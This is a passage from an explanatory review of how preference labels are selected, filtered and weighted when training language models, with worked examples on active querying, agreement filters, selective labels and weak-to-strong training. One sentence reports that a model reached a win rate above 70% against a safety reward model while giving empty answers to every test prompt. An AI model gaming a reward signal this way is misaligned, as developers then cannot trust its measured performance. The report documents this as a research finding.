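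The harmlessness tests covered three of the models with four judges. Active and random selection each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations. With GPT-5-mini, the strongest of those judges, random selection did better for all three models, by 85.1% to 66.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round, 181 seconds compared with 9.

Active selection did sometimes prevent a collapse. When Gemma-2B trained against DeBERTa, random selection cut its accuracy on standard benchmarks by 12.4 points on average, though this varied greatly between runs. Active selection cut it by only 0.4 points on average. Such damage did not always show in win rates. In one run against a safety reward model, Gemma-2B ended up giving empty answers to all 16 test prompts while its win rate rose above 70%.

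The two studies likely disagree because they drew answers from different pools. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and poor answers to most prompts, whereas one model's answers tend to be similar, so there is less contrast between them. The amount of data does not explain the disagreement, since Melikidze and colleagues saw large gains within the first 10,000 pairs.

The two methods also estimate the gap differently. Melikidze and colleagues used reward models that learned from the judge. Oh and colleagues used the DPO score, which is zero for every answer when training begins, so at first it cannot rank the pairs. They tested only this one active method, so their result is evidence against that method more than against active selection in general.

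Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend querying near-ties, which is almost the opposite of what worked for DPO. Their goal is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. They query the pair with the largest value of

$$D - |\hat d\,|,$$

where $\hat d$ is the estimated margin and $D$ is the half-width of its confidence interval. In the example above, the first pair scores 3 and the second scores −3, because its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun leave open whether a reward model trained this way leads to a better language model.

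In Zhao and Jun's theory, the number of labels needed to identify the majority's choice grows roughly as $1/d^2$, where $d$ is the true margin. The margin is 1 when 73% of people prefer one answer and 0.04 when 51% do, so finding the majority takes about 600 times as many labels in the second case. They assume that no pair is exactly tied, since no number of labels would settle a tie. Asking until the winner is clear would therefore use most of the labeling budget on nearly tied questions, where the majority's choice means least.

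Human labels may weaken active querying for the same reason. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, mainly used artificial labels that always favoured the higher-scoring behaviour. With crowdworkers' preferences instead, none of the active methods beat its random version.

### Whom to ask

No specialist can say what the public prefers on rent control, so Gruber and colleagues argue that active querying also requires deciding whether to ask a person or a language model, and which one. Some of the methods they review choose the case and the annotator together, and others look for annotators with varied perspectives.

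It helps to ask "Which answer does this person prefer?" instead of "Which answer is better?", because each person's preference can be known even when people disagree. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to divide a fixed number of such questions among people. A small language model first predicts each person's preferences from a profile. A query then replaces one prediction with the person's actual choice. The quality of the labels for person $i$ across $M$ comparisons is

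$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\ \text{not queried}} (\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2,$$

where $\hat p_{ij}$ is the predicted probability and $Y_{ij}$ is the actual choice, 1 or 0. The table gives averages over four collections of simulated people, with queries for 20% of the comparisons.

| Rule for choosing queries | Everyone | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| Most certain predictions | 82.6% | 78.9% |
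| Random | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| Highest entropy | 86.5% | 82.2% |
| Ding and colleagues' method | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Querying by entropy improved the average by 1.2 points over random selection but gave the worst-served tenth almost no extra benefit, probably because the model is confidently wrong about some people and an entropy rule seldom selects confident predictions. Querying the most certain predictions, a rule related to one Oh and colleagues tested, was barely better than making no queries, since the answers mostly confirmed what the model had predicted. Clear-cut pairs can therefore be good training data for DPO but a poor use of a label-correction budget.

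The method that Ding and colleagues propose looks for confident mistakes by comparing the small model with three stronger ones. If their average prediction is $\mu$, the expected error that a query would remove is

$$e = \mu(1-\hat p)^2 + (1-\mu)\hat p^2.$$

When the small model predicts 90% and the others average 30%, the expected error is 0.57. When all of them predict 50%, it is 0.25. This method therefore selects the first case, whereas selecting by entropy would choose the second. The method still depends on the stronger models not sharing the small model's mistake.

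The method then weights each query by who benefits. Its gain is roughly

$$\frac{e}{M}\; w_i\,(U_i + 0.5)^{\rho - 1},$$

where $w_i$ is a priority that the developer assigns and a lower $\rho$ favours people whose labels are currently poor. With $\rho = -5$, a query for someone at 75% counts about 1.6 times as much as the same query for someone at 85%. Ding and colleagues prove that a developer who maximises the plain average can leave one group short even when the budget could have met every group's needs.

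Doubling the priority weight of a chosen tenth of the people, with $\rho = 1$, sent them more than a third of the queries. Their label quality rose by 9 to 10 points, but it fell for the worst-served tenth and on average overall. Lowering the fairness weight $\rho$ from 1 to −5, without a priority group, helped the worst-served tenth by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Nearly all of that tenth's improvement over the entropy rule therefore came from finding confident mistakes, not from the fairness weight.

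The weighting had little effect on the trained models. Ding and colleagues trained models with DPO on the resulting labels, setting $\rho$ to −5 and doubling the chosen tenth's priority. Their method closed 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on predicted labels and training on true ones, compared with 40% to 49% for entropy. But when they tried four settings of the weights in two of the collections, no measure of how well the trained model predicted the same people's preferences on new comparisons changed by more than 0.13 points. The preferences were synthetic and the priority group was a random tenth, so the experiment does not show how a real minority with distinctive views would fare.

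### Spending 500 appeals on 2,000 doubtful cases

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled cases, uses a confidence threshold to flag 2,000 of them, and has money to appeal 500 to a second judge. The developer leaves any flagged case it doesn't appeal out of training. Of the flagged cases, 1,400 are hard and 600 are contested. The developer measures confidence by agreement among annotators, so the contested cases cluster at the bottom of the ranking and make up 300 of the 500 least certain cases. The second judge is a specialist who can settle any hard case and recognise a contested one. Unknown to the developer, 400 of the 8,000 confident labels (5%) are wrong.

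The developer considers three plans. The first appeals the 500 least certain cases, and the second appeals 500 of the 2,000 at random. The third is a mix: the 250 least certain cases, 150 random ones from the other 1,750 flagged cases, and 100 random ones from the 8,000 that passed. If the 250 least certain cases have the same make-up as the bottom 500, the expected results are:

| Plan | Hard cases settled | Appeals on contested cases | Hard cases still left out | Mistakes found among the 8,000 |
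|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain 500 | 200 | 300 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Random 500 | 350 | 150 | 1,050 | 0 |
| Mix | 211 | 189 | 1,189 | 5 |

The random plan returns the most hard cases to training because it asks about fewer contested ones. This advantage depends on how the developer measures confidence. A reward model's margin is a poor guide to disagreement among people, so if the developer used it, the 500 least certain cases would probably include about as many contested ones as a random 500, and the first two plans would settle about the same number of hard cases. The least certain hard cases may also teach the model more. In *TRACE*, one label chosen by uncertainty was worth about 1.3 random ones. At that rate, the first plan's 200 hard cases would be worth about 267 random ones, still fewer than the random plan's 350.

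The first plan can also lead the developer to overestimate how many cases are contested. Under that plan, 60% of the appealed cases turn out to be contested. If the developer assumed the same rate for the other 1,500, the estimate would be 900 contested cases, when the true number is 300. This is an example of the statistical bias that comes from querying only uncertain cases. The random plan gives an estimate of about 30%, accurate to within about four percentage points. The developer learns nothing from either plan about the 8,000 labels that passed the filter, where the supervisor may be confidently wrong.

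Only the mix checks the confident labels. Finding five mistakes in 100 of them would suggest an error rate between 2% and 11%, or roughly 130 to 900 mistakes among the 8,000. That estimate is imprecise, but it would give the developer reason to spend some of the next budget on the confident labels.

Other papers also combine random selection with uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) starts with a random batch, then chooses cases by a score that combines uncertainty with likely importance to the policy. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) draws a random pool and queries only the most uncertain items in it, to avoid using its queries on a cluster of near-duplicates. In this example, that could mean drawing 1,000 of the 2,000 flagged cases at random and appealing the 500 least certain.

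All three plans handle the contested cases poorly, because one specialist's verdict is weak evidence of how people divide. At the same price per opinion, the money the first plan spends on 300 appeals for these cases would buy five more votes on each of 60 cases. Those votes could go into soft labels, which would keep at least some disputed questions in the training data.

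## Which cases and whose judgements drop out

Keeping only the cases on which annotators agree takes less work than appealing the doubtful ones. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle several kinds of media, removed 15% of its samples because the annotators reached no consensus. The annotators were a small group of PhD students with written criteria for each sample, so the same rule would probably remove more samples where the questions are open and the annotators varied. Such a filter changes how often each opinion appears among the labels and how often each kind of case appears in the data.

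### A 70/30 split after filtering

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B on each of many contested prompts, and a developer shows every prompt to five annotators. If training uses only the prompts on which all five agree, it keeps

$$0.7^5 + 0.3^5 = 0.168 + 0.002 \approx 17\%$$

of them, and 98.6% of those say A. If the developer kept every prompt and used the majority label, 84% would say A. If the developer kept every vote, 70% would. The table repeats the calculation for other splits.

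| People who prefer A | Prompts kept if all five must agree | Kept prompts that say A | Majority labels that say A, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 9% | 88% | 68% |
| 70% | 17% | 98.6% | 84% |
| 80% | 33% | 99.9% | 94% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Requiring $n$ annotators to agree raises the odds of A to the power $n$. If annotators split 70/30 and five must agree, the odds rise from 7:3 to about 69:1. A reward model's margin is the logarithm of these odds, so training on the filtered labels makes the margin five times too large, 4.24 instead of 0.85. A looser rule helps only a little. If four votes out of five are enough, the filter keeps 56% of the prompts, and 94.5% of those are labelled A.

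The calculation assumes that the annotators are independent random draws from the population, that each reports a real preference, and that every prompt has the same split. If each prompt's five annotators instead came from a single community whose members all agree, and 70% of these panels preferred A, the filter would keep every prompt, and A would be preferred on 70% of them. In practice, the split also varies between prompts. If half the prompts divide people 50/50 and half divide them 90/10, the average is still 70%, but the filter keeps a third of the prompts, and nine tenths of those are 90/10 prompts.

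### Fewer contested cases, and fewer dissenters

Suppose a dataset has 800 clear prompts and 200 contested ones, and a filter keeps 95% of the clear prompts and 20% of the contested ones. That leaves 760 clear prompts and 40 contested ones. Overall coverage is still high, at 80%, but contested prompts fall from 20% of the dataset to 5%.

If 99% of people agreed on each clear prompt and 72% on each contested one, requiring five annotators to agree would have about this effect. The 200 contested prompts would collect 1,000 votes, about 280 of them for the less popular answer. Only about 40 of these prompts would keep a label, and on average fewer than one of those labels would support the less popular answer. The remaining labels would also look just like labels on clear prompts. The survey *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that training on pooled labels rewards a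 model equally for a decisive choice whether or not people agreed, which is consistent with reward models giving decisive scores to disputed pairs.

Some annotators also lose more of their votes than others. With a 70/30 split, a vote for A is kept if the other four annotators also choose A, which happens 24% of the time. A vote for B is kept 0.8% of the time. Someone who often sides with the minority can therefore do as much work as everyone else and contribute almost nothing to the training data. Outsiders can rarely check who this happens to because, according to an analysis cited in the same survey, major developers virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022.

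Even when nobody filters the data, models are worse at predicting the ratings of people who often disagree with other annotators. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, trained 15 algorithms on 46 datasets to predict how individual annotators would rate a text. They gave each annotator a disagreement score, the average share of other annotators who rated the same text differently. Prediction errors were significantly larger for annotators with higher scores. They found no significant evidence that annotators who had rated fewer texts were harder to predict, so collecting more ratings from unusual annotators may not close the gap. But careless annotators also disagree with others, and no algorithm could predict random ratings, so the result doesn't prove that the algorithms neglect minority opinions.

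For some purposes the disputed pairs are the most useful part of the data. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a filter for training a reward model for a cultural minority. It keeps the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the minority's label, which are between a third and a half of the total, and discards the rest as generic. An agreement filter on the pooled data would tend to discard the pairs that this filter keeps. However, this filter also keeps minority annotators' mistakes, because they disagree with the general model too.

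### Confidence thresholds and groups

A model's own confidence can also favour some groups of cases over others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this in classifiers that decline to answer when unsure. They used five datasets in which some feature usually accompanies the label without being part of it. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube, and it then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube. Those patients matter most because they may be undiagnosed.

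Jones and colleagues grouped cases by their combination of label and feature. As they raised the confidence threshold, average accuracy improved on all five datasets. Accuracy on the worst group fell steadily for photographs labelled by hair colour, and sometimes rose and sometimes fell on three other datasets, including the X-rays. On the fifth, which contains pairs of sentences, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half the cases, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

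They explain this with a signed confidence, which they also call a margin, although it has nothing to do with the gap between two answers' scores. The margin $m$ equals the classifier's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which leaves an accuracy of

$$\frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}.$$

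Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the smaller group makes up a tenth of the cases.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Smaller | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| Both together | 0.88 | 80% | 91% | 50% |

In the smaller group, confident mistakes are more common than confident correct answers. The threshold removes 74% of the group's correct answers but only 62% of its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including bell curves, a higher threshold always raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

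A group whose accuracy starts above 50% can still fall further behind. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a baseline that kept as many right and as many wrong answers as the classifier did at a given threshold, but chose them at random from all the classifier's right and wrong answers, ignoring groups. The worst group did substantially worse under the classifiers than under this baseline. The gap nearly closed when they trained the classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, but that method requires knowing each training case's group.

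The classifiers in these experiments trained on every case and abstained only when making predictions, so the results do not show what happens to a model that abstains from learning. The results carry over to learning most directly when one model labels data for another and the developer keeps the confident labels, because those labels are themselves confident predictions. In the example above, 91% of the kept labels would be right, which could meet a target for average selective risk, but 68% of the labels kept for the smaller group would be wrong.

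### Rare classes

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about training. It compared ten methods for learning from unreliable labels on seven medical image datasets. One method, Co-teaching, trains two networks side by side, and each learns from the cases on which the other's loss is smallest. The developer sets the share of cases to keep based on the known share of wrong labels.

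Ma and colleagues tested Co-teaching on DermaMNIST, whose training set has 7,008 images of skin lesions in seven classes. One class is much more common than the rest. They changed about 20% of the labels to wrong ones that a trained classifier scored as plausible. Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the common class. In two other classes, it discarded every correctly labelled image early in training, and its accuracy on both was zero.

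For example, suppose one class makes up 67% of the labels and another 1%, and a network early in training has learned little except these frequencies. Its loss is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ on a correctly labelled image of the rare class, and $-\ln 0.67 \approx 0.4$ on any image with the common label, whether that label is right or wrong. A filter that keeps low-loss examples therefore discards correctly labelled images of the rare class while keeping images wrongly given the common label. The network then has no examples from which to learn the rare class, so its loss on that class stays high.

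Average accuracy can hide this. The table gives accuracy over the last few passes through the data.

| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST, 20% | 80.0% | 73.1% |
| DermaMNIST, 50% | 55.4% | 65.7% |
| PathMNIST with rare classes, 20% | 82.5% | 87.6% |

With half the labels wrong, Co-teaching was ten points more accurate overall than ordinary training on DermaMNIST because it did better on the most common class, but it did worse on most classes.

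The last row comes from a test that changed only the class frequencies. PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, has nine classes of similar size. With 20% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class of the original set. Ma and colleagues then removed images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training, but it did worse on the rare classes. This is good evidence that rarity itself, rather than something particular to skin lesions, causes much of the damage.

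Real labelling errors caused similar failures. Community health workers had graded the severity of diabetic eye disease in a set of retinal photographs, and experts later supplied the correct grades. Co-teaching matched ordinary training on the first three of the five grades but failed completely on the last two, which are apparently the most severe. DISC, which selects images by the network's confidence, was accurate only on the first grade, normal eyes, and had almost no success on the other four. Its overall accuracy was still 45.2%, only 1.2 percentage points below ordinary training.

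Ma and colleagues responded by giving each class its own threshold, much as Gui and colleagues recommend ranking cases within a class. This and two other changes raised DISC's accuracy on the retinal photographs to 57.2%, but Ma and colleagues did not report how much the thresholds alone contributed. Per-class thresholds also require a list of classes. In preference data, the equivalent of a rare class could be a dialect or a medical specialty that nobody has marked as a category.

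### Labels that exist only where someone was sure

Co-teaching at least had a label for every image. Sometimes the doubtful cases never receive one, which researchers call the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, illustrate it with bail. A court can observe what a defendant does on release only if a judge grants release. A model trained on the recorded outcomes therefore estimates

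$$P(Y \mid X, D = 1) \quad \text{instead of} \quad P(Y \mid X),$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $X$ is what the model can see, and $D = 1$ means that the judge released the defendant. The same thing happens if annotators may skip the prompts they are unsure about. The model learns what annotators choose when they feel confident, and then has to answer the prompts they skipped.

If labels went missing completely at random, the remaining ones would still represent the whole set. When some types of case are labelled less often than others, a common correction is to weight each labelled case by one divided by its chance of having a label, so that a case from a type with a 10% chance counts ten times. This works only if every type of case has some chance of a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that human decisions often violate this condition. For example, some defendants are ineligible for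 bail by law, so their outcomes on release are never observed and weighting cannot account for them.

The repair also fails if the model's inputs don't include the reason for the gap. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies this problem in tests for blocked heart arteries. A definite diagnosis requires an invasive procedure, which doctors order based partly on an electrocardiogram (ECG) and partly on symptoms and blood tests. Some forms of the disease don't show up on the ECG. A patient with a normal ECG usually has the procedure only if something else is alarming, so among patients who undergo the procedure, a normal ECG can look like a sign of disease.

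The simulation in their paper shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10% of patients have the invisible form of the disease. With the testing rates from the simulation, the risks come out like this:

| Patients | Risk with a normal ECG | Risk with a very abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 43% | 42% |
| Untested | 7% | 42% |

A model that learned the first row perfectly would rate the normal ECG as slightly riskier than the very abnormal one, although among untested patients the very abnormal ECG carries about six times the risk. In the simulation, weighting by the true testing probabilities, which depend on the hidden symptoms, prevented such reversals, but weighting based only on the model's inputs did not.

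Real patients showed a similar pattern. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict from the ECG which tested patients would need a stent or bypass surgery. The AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770 among tested patients. The researchers also followed untested patients for heart attacks, deaths and other serious events over 30 days. The models' AUC for these events was between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing. Some decline was likely because the two outcomes differ. But a model trained to detect complete artery blockages, which are often visible on an ECG, reached 0.709 on the same untested patients and events. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

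The same could happen in AI training if the supervisor's confidence depends on information the learner never receives. Suppose reviewers label a tidy program only after a user has reported a bug, but label untidy programs routinely. Most of the tidy programs in the training data will then be faulty, and the model may learn to treat tidiness as a warning sign.

### Learning from what experts agree on

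When outcomes are missing because experts always make the same decision, that decision may serve as a label. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient for a disease, they are probably confident that such patients don't have it. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore propose using the experts' decision as the label wherever the experts are consistent, and the observed outcomes elsewhere.

Most records contain only one expert's decision per case, so consistency between experts is hard to measure. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate it in two steps. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and select the cases where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. They then calculate how much each prediction would change if one expert's cases counted slightly more, and reject the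 cases where one or a few experts account for the prediction.

The researchers tested the method on emergency patients' vital signs, with 20 simulated experts deciding who needed priority. When the experts judged some kinds of patient reliably and others badly, adding their consistent decisions raised the AUC from 0.796 to about 0.86. The researchers then made the experts biased against women.

| Simulated bias | AUC, observed outcomes only | AUC, consistent decisions added |
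|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method handled biases that left some disagreement in the records. It failed when all the experts shared an absolute bias, because their decisions about women then looked like the most reliable in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that no one can tell from the decisions alone whether experts agree because they know something or because they share a prejudice, so someone has to bring in outside knowledge of the field.

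An agreement filter carries the same risk. When all the annotators make the same prejudiced judgement, the filter gives it full weight, as it would the shared mistakes of Kohli's judges. It also removes the cases where one annotator's dissent might have exposed the prejudice.

### Several acceptable answers

Forcing annotators to choose a winner can also make people seem more divided than they are. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three people judged the three answers to each prompt, marking each answer as acceptable or not and giving a short reason. More than one answer may be acceptable when a prompt asks, for example, which year Malaysia became independent, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 but Malaysia in its wider form dates from 1963.

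On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three judges. A developer who trains only on the most accepted answer would treat the others as losers. Answers in position C were the most accepted on 14 prompts but had majority support on 73. Answers in position A were the most accepted on 57 prompts and those in position B on 36, although the two had majority support on about the same number of prompts (79 for A and 80 for B). Part of A's lead may come from how Chua and colleagues broke ties, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

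The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it appears. The judges accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more answers were no less likely to side with the majority, but that would probably also be true if people accepted answers at random. The judges' written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

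The study does show that people often accept more than one answer. Judges did so in 70% of their evaluations, and each of the 20 judges accepted more than one answer per prompt on average. A three-to-two vote on rent control could therefore come from five people who would accept either answer. A developer who dropped that pair for lack of consensus would then lose the useful information that all five find both answers acceptable.

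### When disagreement is plain error

Whether the filter distorts the data or cleans it depends on why annotators disagree. So far, the votes for B have counted as opinions, but they could also be mistakes. If A is correct and each annotator has a 30% chance of a slip, then by the same arithmetic, requiring five annotators to agree raises the share of correct labels from 70% to 98.6%.

Some rejected labels are clearly mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to decide which preference labels to keep and which to reverse, then checked the results with people, who agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. On pairs where people split 70/30, agreement would be about 70%, so at most about 27% of the reversed pairs can have been that contested. By the same reasoning, up to 47% of the kept pairs could be that contested, so agreement between reward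 models does not guarantee agreement between people. The result also depended on the reward models used. With one older model, people agreed with only 57% of the reversals, little better than chance.

Asking the same annotators again is one way to separate error from opinion. If a 70/30 split comes from random errors, a person who answers twice will give the same answer $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time. If it comes from settled views, the figure should be close to 100%. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar checks with reworded questions and reordered answer options. People respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing, and a vote that changes with the wording is poor evidence of a preference.

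Patterns across people also help distinguish systematic disagreement from random error. A Malaysian youth survey that Chua and colleagues cite found the country almost evenly split, 49% to 48%, between keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and treating all races and religions equally. But 73% of young Malays favoured the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia favoured equal treatment. Random errors would not produce such a difference. The pattern shows that the disagreement is systematic, but not that both sides are right, since a group can share a mistake.

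Annotators may disagree consistently because they interpret the question differently, even if they agree about the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each would give the same ratings if asked again. Dropping their votes would discard three sound judgements, and averaging them would produce a score that doesn't measure any one quality. Asking about each quality separately would solve this.

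## How a model behaves on cases it was not trained on

A model's answer to a case that training skipped depends on the behaviour it learned in earlier training and on how it generalises from the cases that were kept. Which matters more depends on how closely the kept cases resemble the skipped one and whether they all train the model towards similar behaviour.

### Old habits and new lessons

Suppose a model starts with a margin of 0.4 for answer A over the firmer answer B on the rent-control pair, which gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. Training skips that pair but includes 1,000 factual pairs in which a firm answer beats a hedged one. If each of these pairs moves the rent-control margin 0.002 toward B, the margin ends at −1.6 and A's chance falls to 17%. If half of the kept pairs favoured the hedged answer, the shifts would cancel and A's chance would stay at 60%.

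The model is therefore likely to keep its old behaviour on the skipped cases when the kept cases have little in common with them, when the effects of the kept cases cancel out, or when training is short or has a strong KL penalty. It is likely to generalise from the kept cases when they share some feature, such as firmness, that also appears in the skipped ones.

A model's performance on new cases can depend heavily on their surface resemblance to its training examples. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small graph problems improved results on larger ones for every method except ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When the same procedures appeared in a different form, results barely changed or got worse.

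Some developers deliberately rely on what a model learned in earlier training. In weak-to-strong training, a smaller model labels data for a larger one, to simulate people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) train the larger model to estimate the probability that it already knows an answer. When the estimate is above 80%, they use the larger model's answer as the label instead of the smaller model's.

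With a 1.8-billion-parameter model supervising a 14-billion-parameter one, this method raised accuracy on science questions from 88.1% to 90.6%. Training on correct labels gave 93.4%. Accuracy on two reading-comprehension tasks rose by about 2.5 percentage points each. When Lang and colleagues removed the step that uses the larger model's own answers, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The questions they used have known answers, and the larger model was usually right. On a contested question such as rent control, the same method would train the model to keep whatever leaning it already had.

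### From easy cases to hard ones

A confidence filter tends to keep easy cases, so its effect on hard ones depends on how far the lessons carry. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this with six benchmarks. They estimated each question's difficulty from the recorded answers of more than 4,000 language models, using the formula

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}},$$

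where $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry curve with a model and a question in place of two answers. They sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time, and tested each on the other nine.

Models improved on questions close in difficulty to those they had trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, models that trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins but deteriorated quickly on the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, models could do worse than before training. This happened in both directions, so training only on hard questions did not solve the problem either.

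Each bin held between about 76 and 1,200 questions, and such small training sets may explain part of the weak transfer. Kordi and colleagues point out that earlier studies also disagree. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that easy data prepared models for hard questions almost as well as hard data did, whereas Pikus and colleagues (2025) got the best results from the hardest examples. Some of these studies used human ratings of difficulty, such as school grade. Those ratings correlated only weakly with how difficult the questions were for language models, so a "hard" set may have contained many questions that were easy for the models.

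In reinforcement learning, a prompt that the model nearly always solves produces almost no update. In *Chart-RL* (2026), a study of models that read charts, training on easy tasks soon reached about 90% accuracy and then stalled. This training lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, while training on hard tasks raised them by 17% and 12%.

Adding easy problems to hard ones can even slow progress on the hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 mathematics problems that a four-billion-parameter model almost never solved, even with many attempts, then added 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. The model initially improved faster on the hard problems than it did without the easier ones, but it levelled off sooner and ended up solving fewer. It did worse still when the added problems were ones it solved 60% of the time. Qu and colleagues attribute this to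 interference, in which training concentrates on problems where the model already earns some reward. Showing the model the beginning of a human solution to each hard problem during training did help, and the model then solved more of these problems even without the hint.

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports the opposite result on a graph path-finding task. Training on the hard version alone gave no reward, but training on a mixture of all difficulties let the model solve the hard version. The two results are compatible if transfer requires a shared method and steps of intermediate difficulty. Smaller graphs require the same kind of search as larger ones, but two competition math problems may share no method. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), which studied models that learn from a stronger model's feedback on their own answers, also found that training on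 only very easy or only very hard problems generally worked less well than training on a varied mixture.

Cases of medium difficulty therefore matter most for a developer who filters by confidence. Training on them may help the model with hard cases, but there is little reason to expect much improvement on the hardest cases if the filter keeps only the easiest.

### Skipping a weak supervisor's labels

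The best evidence for abstention comes from weak-to-strong training, where wrong labels are common. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B answer each mathematics question ten times. They trained Llama 3 70B only on questions where enough of the ten answers agreed. They then had the larger model answer the skipped questions, kept the answers it gave consistently, and retrained it from the start on both sets.

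On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 18.2% after training on all the labels, 34.0% after filtering and 35.2% after relabelling. The filtered model also beat one trained on the correct solutions, so something besides correctness must have contributed to its accuracy, perhaps the style of the worked answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, accuracy was 75.2% after training on all the labels. The table shows the results for four thresholds.

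| Share of answers that must agree | After filtering | After relabelling, consistent answers only | After relabelling, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.0% | 80.9% | 78.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| 70% | 80.3% | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| 80% | 80.1% | 80.7% | 79.6% |

Training on the filtered labels beat training on all the labels at every threshold. Shi and colleagues report that filtering too strictly made results worse, although the drop in the table between the 70% and 80% thresholds is only three of the 1,319 test questions. They attribute the worse results to the loss of hard and unusual questions. As they raised the threshold, average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%.

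In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a different signal. They train a small network to predict from the weaker model's internal activations whether its answer is correct, then keep the labels with the highest predicted chance of being correct. For mathematics, they trained the network on one collection of problems, used it to filter the labels for another, and tested the stronger model on a difficult competition exam. Filtered labels gave 89% to 92% of the improvement that correct labels gave, compared with 73% to 85% for the same number of unfiltered labels. The unfiltered labels were already quite useful, as we would expect from the $2p-1$ argument.

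The chess experiment separates the effect of better labels from the effect of easier cases. The weakest model found the best move in only 6.9% of test puzzles, but 95% of the labels that passed the filter were correct. The filter also favoured easier puzzles. The table gives the accuracy of four larger models after training on equal numbers of puzzles.

| Puzzles | Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
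|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Weak model's | 22.1% | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
| Random, but as easy as the filtered ones | Weak model's | 24.8% | 29.7% | 32.7% | 35.9% |
| Filtered | Weak model's | 25.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Filtered | Correct | 24.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% | 43.6% |
| Random | Correct | 23.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 39.9% |

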